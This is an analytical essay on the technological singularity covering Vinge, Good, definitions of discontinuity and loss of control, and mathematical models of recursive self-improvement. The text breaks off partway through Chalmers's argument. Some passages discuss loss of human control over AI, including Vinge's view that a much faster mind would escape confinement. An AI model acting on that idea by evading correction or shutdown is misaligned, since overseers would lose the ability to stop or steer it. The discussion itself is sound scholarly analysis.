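# Whether a technological singularity would break the earlier rules of change and end human control

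## What Good and Vinge claimed, and what the words mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines smarter than people drive progress so fast that human affairs change fundamentally. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He predicted that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, the change will be "a throwing away of all the previous rules" and "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

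That sentence contains three claims: the old rules no longer apply, the change is a runaway, meaning that it feeds on itself and keeps speeding up, and nobody can control it. Vinge combined the three, but they need not occur together. A fire in a stove feeds on itself but stays under control, and a driver can lose control of a car that is slowing down.

Vinge was writing about the rules of human affairs, not the laws of physics. He began the sentence with "From the human point of view", and in a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he replaced that opening with a reference to "all the human rules". His examples also come from human affairs: automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs, and science-fiction writers whose most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

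He expected a runaway because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection can try out the results. People can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, Vinge thought, open a gap as wide again. One of the things they would work on is still more intelligent machines, on a still shorter timescale. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for this feedback loop, in which AI helps build its successor, which is then better at building the next one. An intelligence explosion is what the loop might produce: rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability, caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. (Vinge also thought that computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology might produce superhuman intelligence.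 Most later argument concerns AI.)

Vinge was unusually specific about timing, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. At the end of 2026, four years of that range remain. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If the singularity were not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress.

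### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's essay. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute published the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The wording is Ulam's, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the theme of acceleration back further, to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction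 to a general "Law of Acceleration".

Worry about control has a separate origin. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that the species should still feel greatly humbled. The passage does not describe a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

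In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

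Good attached that condition only to the claim about the last invention. He thought the explosion would come whether or not the machine was docile, and that docility would decide whether people could then stop inventing and leave the rest to the machine. He thought a machine could be docile during an explosion, so he was already treating the explosion and the loss of control as separate in 1965. The condition has a weakness, since the advice on control comes from the machine that needs controlling. Later writers often leave the condition out. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) both quote the passage and stop just before it.

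Vinge quoted the condition in full, but it did not reassure him. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". In his view, such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The complaint is a little unfair, because Good did see dangers. He opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, which is far from Vinge's mood. But he soon valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, and added that "the sign is uncertain". He also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had wanted the United Nations to control, sooner or later, the only such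 machine, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Vinge still had a point, since the famous passage gives no reason to expect something so far ahead of its makers to be docile.

The 1962 paper is useful in another way, because it contains a definition of "explosive". Good meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That is a comparison with the past and implies nothing infinite. (He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.)

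### One word, several theses

Vinge took part of his image from physics. In a 1983 essay, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes, he said the coming change would be as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time inside a black hole. The same paper reports more recent uses of the image. In February 2025 the entrepreneur Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further, saying, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

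An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) explains that an outside observer cannot see past it and that nothing that has crossed it can escape. The metaphor therefore carries two ideas, that we cannot see what lies beyond a point and that we cannot return from it. Vinge was writing about the first in 1983, while Altman's remark sounds more like the second. Neither idea implies the other. Somebody who sells a house cannot easily undo the sale but knows quite well what will happen next. Nobody can predict the toss of a coin, but anyone can toss it again.

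"Takeoff", Altman's other word, means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which lasts a few days or even hours, from a soft one, which lasts years and might leave time to plan. A singularity in his sense can happen at either speed.

The word also comes from mathematics, and this causes a common misunderstanding. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, often by growing without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that doubles every year gets very large but is still finite on any date. The first quibble in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* is that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. Vinge, for example, wrote of an "exponential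 runaway". In the 2005 slides he explained that nothing need become infinite. He meant a place "where the rules profoundly change", and after which the future is harder to predict than it was after earlier advances.

Some equations have a finite-time singularity, meaning that the modelled quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature. One was literally infinite progress, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He regretted that critics used the mathematical sense to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Another meaning, the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down, is nearly the opposite of Vinge's.

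The most useful classification is an older, shorter one by Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who takes part in the debate himself. He divided views of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He associated the school of accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to bring as much change as the past did will expect too little. In its strong form, the school holds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

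Yudkowsky placed Vinge in the event-horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that smarter minds will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that predicting a smarter mind requires being at least as smart, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school, whose advocates include Good and Yudkowsky, is that intelligence produces technology, so if technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction, and that capability surges to superintelligence (minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones) before it meets any physical limit.

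The core claims support one another. Someone who accepts that advances in technology speed up further advances can easily accept that better minds would strengthen the effect, or that the result would be strange. The strong claims mostly conflict, and the three cannot all be true. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. Under the strong event-horizon thesis, no such prediction is possible. The forecaster also assumes that progress keeps its old pace, but under the strong explosion thesis, faster minds would speed it up. The strong explosion thesis also conflicts with the strong event-horizon thesis, because it is itself a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

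Vinge's essay doesn't belong to a single school. It begins with acceleration, takes the explosion from Good and ends at the wall, and Sandberg notes that it uses several meanings of "singularity". Vinge also did not hold to the strong claim of the event-horizon school. In *Singularity*, an online debate in 1998, he reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), an economist who had objected to the word "unknowable", replied that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean it literally.

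### Four kinds of discontinuity

People who call the singularity a break with the past, or a discontinuity, may mean any of four things. Two of them concern growth, and a savings account shows how they differ. If the account holder pays in a large inheritance, her balance rises in a day to a level that interest alone would have taken decades to reach, then earns interest at the same rate as before. This is a *jump off the trend*. If she instead moves her savings from an account that pays fifty pounds a year to one that pays five per cent of the balance, the balance doesn't change that day, but it now follows *a new growth law* and moves further each year from what the old account would have held.

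The *end of predictability* can happen without a jump or a new law. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon six weeks from now, even though the physics of the air will be the same then as it is today. This sort of discontinuity depends partly on the forecaster, and a better forecaster might be able to predict further ahead.

There is also *a change in who decides*. An elderly man signs a power of attorney that lets his daughter manage his affairs. She now makes the decisions, even though his house and savings are unchanged and the neighbours could guess what she will do with them.

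Vinge's essay has elements of all four meanings. Change "in the blink of an eye" suggests a jump, and progress on ever shorter timescales suggests a new growth law. He also describes the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded", which concerns prediction. His comparison with the rise of human life on Earth concerns control, since other animals then had little influence over what happened to them. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. If an AI system's test scores rise sharply in a single month, that is a jump, but the growth law may or may not have changed.

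Sandberg describes a simple model, which he credits to Yudkowsky, that shows how much the senses of "singularity" can differ. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence starts far below X and grows along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. It never jumps or accelerates, and its growth law never changes. But people are bad at noticing differences between minds much duller than their own, so for a long time the machines seem to make no progress. Then the line passes through the rather narrow human range and keeps rising, which looks like a sudden leap to the people watching. The machines are now ahead, and this may also change who makes the decisions.

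Whether accelerating growth throws away the previous rules depends on whether "rules" means the equation that describes the growth or the pace of life people were used to. A quantity can grow slowly for centuries and then explode while following the same equation throughout.

### Control of a system and control of the process

Loss of control can be defined as a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems and cannot regain the ability to do so.

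Official definitions differ mainly over the second part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't mention regaining it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its 2026 edition, as ASIS International summarises it, treats recovery as something that can be expensive or even impossible. If a model ignores a shutdown command for an hour, until an engineer cuts the power, people have lost control of it under the European definition but not under the 2025 report's. Vinge's "beyond any hope of control" fits the stricter definition.

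*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys the wider literature and finds no common definition. It reports that some researchers appear to suggest that people may lose control once AI systems become more intelligent than they are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places the threshold at the point where developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. Both wordings have a drawback here, because they settle by definition something that needs an argument. If being less intelligent than AI systems counts as losing control, then a singularity brings loss of control automatically, and if failing to predict a system is enough, then so does the event horizon. Yet the owner of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves and can still switch it off, so it seems better to leave intelligence and predictability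 out of the definition and ask separately how they affect control.

The meaning of "control" also depends on what is being controlled. Control of a system is the ability to correct, stop or direct that system. Control of the process is the ability to slow, stop or steer AI development itself. People could have the first without the second, just as every car in a city can have good brakes while nobody controls how much traffic there is.

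When Vinge asked how bad things might get if the singularity "can not be prevented or confined", he separated control of the process (preventing it) from control of a machine (confining it). He thought prevention was hopeless because competitors would press ahead regardless, and confinement was hopeless because a much faster mind would find its way out. His most famous sentence, though, is about the process, since it describes change running away beyond any hope of control. Good's condition about docility is about the machine, so both men could be right. Every AI system might do exactly what its operators ask while nobody controls the pace of development. It is also possible that governments could halt all further development but fail to control one system already at large.

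*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related distinction using a general theory of control based on setting and achieving goals. Control exists at different levels, and people who lose it at a lower, less crucial level may still have it at a higher one. For example, a company that cannot correct one of its models may still be able to withdraw it from the market.

Even Vinge was less absolute than his own phrase. In 1993 he wrote that people initiate the singularity and have some freedom to set its initial conditions. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (September 2005), he suggested that technology which amplifies human intelligence might let researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. It might not slow the transition, but it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". That control would be limited, since people could influence the direction of the process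 but perhaps not its speed.

Separating the claims in Vinge's sentence leaves three questions. Does an intelligence explosion imply a discontinuity, and if so, in which of the four senses? Does it imply that people lose control of the systems or of the process? And could people lose control without an explosion, for instance by handing over one decision after another to systems that are inconvenient to overrule?

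## How a self-improvement loop could grow without limit

A feedback loop does not always produce runaway growth. A student who learns to read faster can use that skill to study speed reading, but her gains soon shrink and then stop. Recursive self-improvement might fade in the same way, produce steady growth, or run away as Good and Vinge expected. The outcome depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how long each cycle takes. Both factors can go into an equation, and some of the resulting equations have solutions that reach infinity on a date that can be calculated.

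### The growth equation

A common model of recursive self-improvement consists of a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A stands for the capability of AI systems, on whatever scale one chooses. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which capability rises, and k sets the general pace. The growth exponent, r, determines how strongly that speed depends on current capability. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r. If r is 0, the speed stays the same, so better AI does not speed up AI research. If r is 1, the speed doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples.

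The table follows a system that starts at A = 1, with k at 0.5 a year.

| r | Kind of growth | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | slower than a straight line | 1.41 | 1.73 | 3.3 |
| 0 | straight line | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1,024 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 2 | infinite | – |

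When r is below 1, A eventually passes every level, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, about 1.4 years here. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation has a finite-time singularity.

With r at 2, growth is not especially dramatic in the first year, when A reaches 2, but A then reaches 4 after a year and a half and 8 after a year and three quarters. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Here the fraction is one half, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 2.

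*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the latest date at which such a process can reach infinity. In the notation used here it is A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level. For the example, it gives 1/0.5, or two years. With r at 1.1 it gives 20 years, and with r at 1.01 it gives 200. The roboticist Moravec (*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, 2003) was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 would do. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future but still occurs. It can be very hard to see coming, because after two years the system with r at 1.1 has reached 2.87 and the exponential one 2.72, and few measurements of AI capability are precise enough to tell those apart.

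In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) explains how an exponent above 1 can arise even though research usually gets harder as a field matures. He starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0 because people tend to find the easy ideas first. If the number of human researchers stays constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth does not explode.

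That changes when AI systems do the research. Let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. Whenever A doubles, a fixed stock of computers supports twice as much research labour, so L now grows in proportion to A. With A in place of L, the exponents combine into r = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down. For example, if λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.8. Finding out which case is closer to real AI research requires measurement.

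Ord points out that this is really a model of a "labour explosion", in which the amount of work that AI researchers can do grows explosively, though each of them may be no cleverer than before. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend their time making themselves more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), which gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. To find the time for the whole climb, one adds up all the small times:

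t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total time is finite, there is a singularity, provided the speed stays above zero throughout. For the example with r at 2, the total is two years. For exponential growth, it is infinite, because there are infinitely many doublings and each takes 1.4 years. Jafari and colleagues use the same kind of test, which mathematicians associate with Osgood.

If dA/dt = A log A, the speed rises a little more than in proportion to A, because log A also grows, though very slowly. If A starts at 2, it squares itself in each equal interval of time, going from 2 to 4, then to 16, 256 and 65,536. This pattern, called double exponential growth, outpaces every exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so log A, and therefore A, is finite on every date. Each doubling takes less time than the last, with one in the first interval, two in the second, four in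 the third and eight in the fourth, but infinitely many doublings still take infinitely many intervals.

Moravec had found the same boundary in 2003. When he tried the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), he got a double exponential, "but without a singularity". When he squared the bracket, he got a singularity at t = 1. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, and a further logarithm gives a quadruple one, both without a singularity. Raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

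Ray Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky placed in the school of accelerating change, preferred A log A. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he used the value of a network as an analogy. The internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. In Ord's version for AI, A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to log A as the community grows. Kurzweil's other reason was that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

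The network analogy is at least an argument about how the loop works. The finiteness of the world is a poor guide to the equation, because an equation can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the end. Kurzweil had also derived a double exponential earlier by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg saw no clear reason for these resources to be independent of the growth in knowledge. If more knowledge led to even slightly more computing resources, Kurzweil's equations would have a finite-time singularity.

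The gap between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow in these models. If the exponent on A falls from 1 to 0.99, growth eventually becomes slower than exponential despite the logarithm, and if it rises to 1.01, there is a singularity. Ord would have considered the gap an interesting footnote, except that all these equations leave something out.

### Why the length of the loop matters

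The equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research the instant it exists. But engineers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, where a microphone picks up its own amplified sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough. In AI research a step may take months or years, and then a smooth curve can be badly misleading.

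Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the example with r at 2 runs in steps of exactly one year, A rises by 0.5 × A² at the end of each year. It reaches 1.5 after one year and 2.6 after two, when the smooth version reaches infinity. It then climbs to 6, 24, 324 and 53,000, and passes a billion after seven years. A is still finite on every date, because the system has completed a finite number of loops by then and each loop has added a finite amount.

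As long as the steps have some minimum length, neither shortening them nor increasing the gain from each one would produce a singularity. This would be true even if each loop replaced A with something like e^A, which produces towers of exponents.

A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if the generation times of all the loops add up to a finite total while their gains in A add up to infinity. He names the condition on the times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever shorter stretches to reach the finish.

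Shrinking is not enough by itself. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year also shrink towards zero, but their sum passes every number if one keeps going, so they allow only a finite number of loops before any date. Ord uses a pair of extreme cases to show how little the gains matter in comparison. In one, the nth loop takes a time of 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity. In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01, a barely shorter time, and adds only 1/n to A, so that the gains dwindle from loop to loop. That does lead to a singularity. (It would be in no hurry. If the first loop took a year, infinity would arrive after about a century.)

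The reason is easier to see with a staircase, which can get steeper without limit if its steps get taller or narrower. If the steps only get taller, any finite stretch of floor still holds a finite number of them. But if they get narrower fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite stretch, and the staircase rises without limit there even if every step is the same height.

This is also why generation time is a better measure to watch than the more familiar doubling time. In the example with yearly steps, A grows from about 53,000 to 1.4 billion in the seventh year, which is more than 14 doublings, or one every 25 days on average. Someone who knew only the doubling times would see them shrink towards zero and might expect a singularity, even though every loop still takes a full year.

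Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. He uses a reproduction number, like those used in epidemiology, to compare how much an extra improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become in the meantime. If the number is above 1, the effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Spending more on researchers and computers speeds up progress but, in his basic model, does not change the reproduction number. However fast the research goes, the effect can multiply by the reproduction number at most once per cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most once every six months unless the cycle gets shorter.

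Slow training runs would not necessarily prevent an explosion. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining every new model from scratch would make software progress accelerate somewhat more slowly but would not stop it from accelerating. This is compatible with Ord's theorem. Delay rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress still accelerates whenever each loop brings a larger percentage gain than the last, even if the loops never get shorter.

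### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Faster computers are one way the loop might get shorter. Solomonoff (1985) asked in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* what would happen once AI systems could do the work of computer scientists. Ord retells the idea as a simple series. Suppose AI systems are trying to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes 24 months. Because they run on computers themselves, they then work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes 12 months. The one after that takes 6 months, then 3, and so on. All the doublings together take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ... = 48 months, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

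Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because making and installing new chips takes at least that long. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. At 48 months, computers have doubled in speed six times and are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles every month. This growth is only exponential, but it multiplies their speed by 4,096 each year, and by the end of the fifth year they are more than 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

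Solomonoff's own, more detailed model assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when only the existing community of computer scientists works on it. Spending on AI enlarges the community and shortens the doubling time in proportion, so a community twice the size needs two years. The equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if the yearly budget could buy AI equal to the whole human community at the starting price of computing. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. A budget one hundredth the size makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing soon makes up for the missing money.

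In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025 the hardware for 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. The calculation covers only the hardware and assumes that somebody has worked out how to make such machines think. Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. "Though infinity is a bit high", he wrote, the scientific community could well grow at least a hundredfold in those years. He explained that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weakest part of his own equations was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, which had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated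 circuits.

In an afterthought, he had already argued against the assumption that λ is at most 1. The parts of one large machine could share all their information in full detail, while people who work together can share only what they manage to put into words. A machine with n times the capacity might therefore do much more than n times the science. He may be right, but nobody had such a machine to test in 1985, and his equations don't include the effect.

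Moravec tried several models of the same kind. The first, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), assumes that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people produce the knowledge, the result is the steady exponential of Moore's law. If computers produce it, their speed follows the curve −1/t, which rises very slowly at first, resembles an exponential around t = −1 and becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec soon decided that the assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and he weakened it. Growth is exponential when computing power is proportional to knowledge, but there is again a singularity when it is proportional to the square of knowledge. Computing power could follow the square if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion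 to knowledge.

The same threshold appears in the series of doublings. If the machines in the nth loop are n² times as fast as the first ones, the loops take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5, ... months, which add up to about 39 months. If they are only n times as fast, the loops take 24, 12, 8, 6, ... months, and the total grows without limit.

### When the measure produces the infinity

A quantity can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine breaks down ten times in every thousand hours of work, and its makers reduce that number by two each year, it will stop breaking down after five years. The average interval between failures rises from 100 hours to 125, 167, 250 and 500, and then to infinity. The interval follows a perfect hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, but the machine has only become completely reliable.

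Ord describes such cases using a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, an artefact of how the equations label points in space and time. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is different, because no change of coordinates removes it. For the machine in the example, the interval between failures becomes infinite, but this is a coordinate singularity, because the percentage of hours without a failure only reaches 100.

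One of the best-known measures of AI progress could become infinite without the system's abilities becoming unlimited. The research organisation METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of skilled human work. In recent years time horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in the test, however long they were. But it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Ord also doubts that improvement on such a measure could drive an explosion, because it measures task length rather than speed, and a system that makes fewer mistakes does not necessarily complete the loop in less and less time.

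Taking the logarithm of a measure is a milder change, but it can alter the apparent kind of growth. Chess Elo ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, and there may be no fact about which is the natural one. The choice between a measure and its logarithm can therefore affect whether growth counts as super-exponential, but it doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

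Measuring capability on a scale with a maximum can remove a singularity. Jafari and colleagues, for instance, define capability by how far an AI system's errors on a set of benchmark tasks have fallen towards the lowest possible error. Once every error has reached its minimum, capability on this scale cannot rise. If they have placed those minimums correctly, hyperbolic growth on their scale can only be temporary, whatever the exponent.

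### Ceilings on growth and the likely course of an explosion

The debate does not depend on a literal infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject believes in one, and he treats a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model omits will take over before then. Sandberg defends such models against economists who rule them out on principle. These economists argue that an exponent above 1 makes knowledge infinite at some future date, while an exponent below 1 means it must have started from zero at some past date. They consider both absurd, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model does not have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, but astronomers can still use it to calculate orbits.

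*From AGI to ASI*, by a group at Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), takes much the same position. It argues that in finite systems, frictions usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity, so that growth follows an S-shaped curve. The group does not claim to know at what point this would happen in AI research.

How high the limit on intelligence is matters more than whether one exists. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, and it could not predict chaotic systems indefinitely. The energy of a single star could support only an intelligence well below that level. The best possible silicon chips, the best possible neural networks, or a shortage of training data on certain subjects might set a lower limit still. An intelligence explosion might also stop well short of the limits of intelligence because of a flaw in the AI system that started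 it. Ord complains that people often assume an explosion would reach those limits, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient.

Some limits on growth are certain but very distant. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a conventional computer must spend to erase one bit. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on material resources can't stay exponential for ever. Burtsev's model has a nearer limit. In the model, research within one approach to AI gets harder as the approach nears exhaustion, and the reproduction number falls towards zero. Self-amplification then ends unless somebody finds a new approach.

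A limit on speed, unlike a limit on capability, would not stop growth. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes linear if each loop adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each loop adds a fixed percentage. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Genewein and colleagues add that even researchers who think at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

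Ord combines the two kinds of limit to describe a plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Growth is exponential at first, at human speed, while people do the research. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

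In the version of Solomonoff's example with the one-month minimum, the super-exponential stretch lasts about four years and produces six doublings. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, another 14 doublings follow at one a month, so most of the rise comes after the doublings stop getting faster. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a billion times the starting level, adds only ten months to the climb. Even a loop that never accelerated, but made research ten times faster, would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

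It would be hard to tell from the data which course AI is on. Suppose capability, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows about 1,300-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite. Yet anyone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^r would conclude from the first three months that a singularity was coming. Jafari and colleagues propose to test for a runaway by estimating from records how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability, which amounts to measuring r. Ord accepts a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future of the loop, including levels of capability that no system has reached. He would therefore also look at how r has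 been changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

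## The philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion

The growth equation shows what follows if the exponent is above 1, but it is not evidence that AI research has such an exponent. Good's argument does not fill this gap, because each machine might improve on its maker by less than the previous machine did. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom tried to fill it, but David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues that both failed.

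### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
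2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive before long unless something prevents it. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

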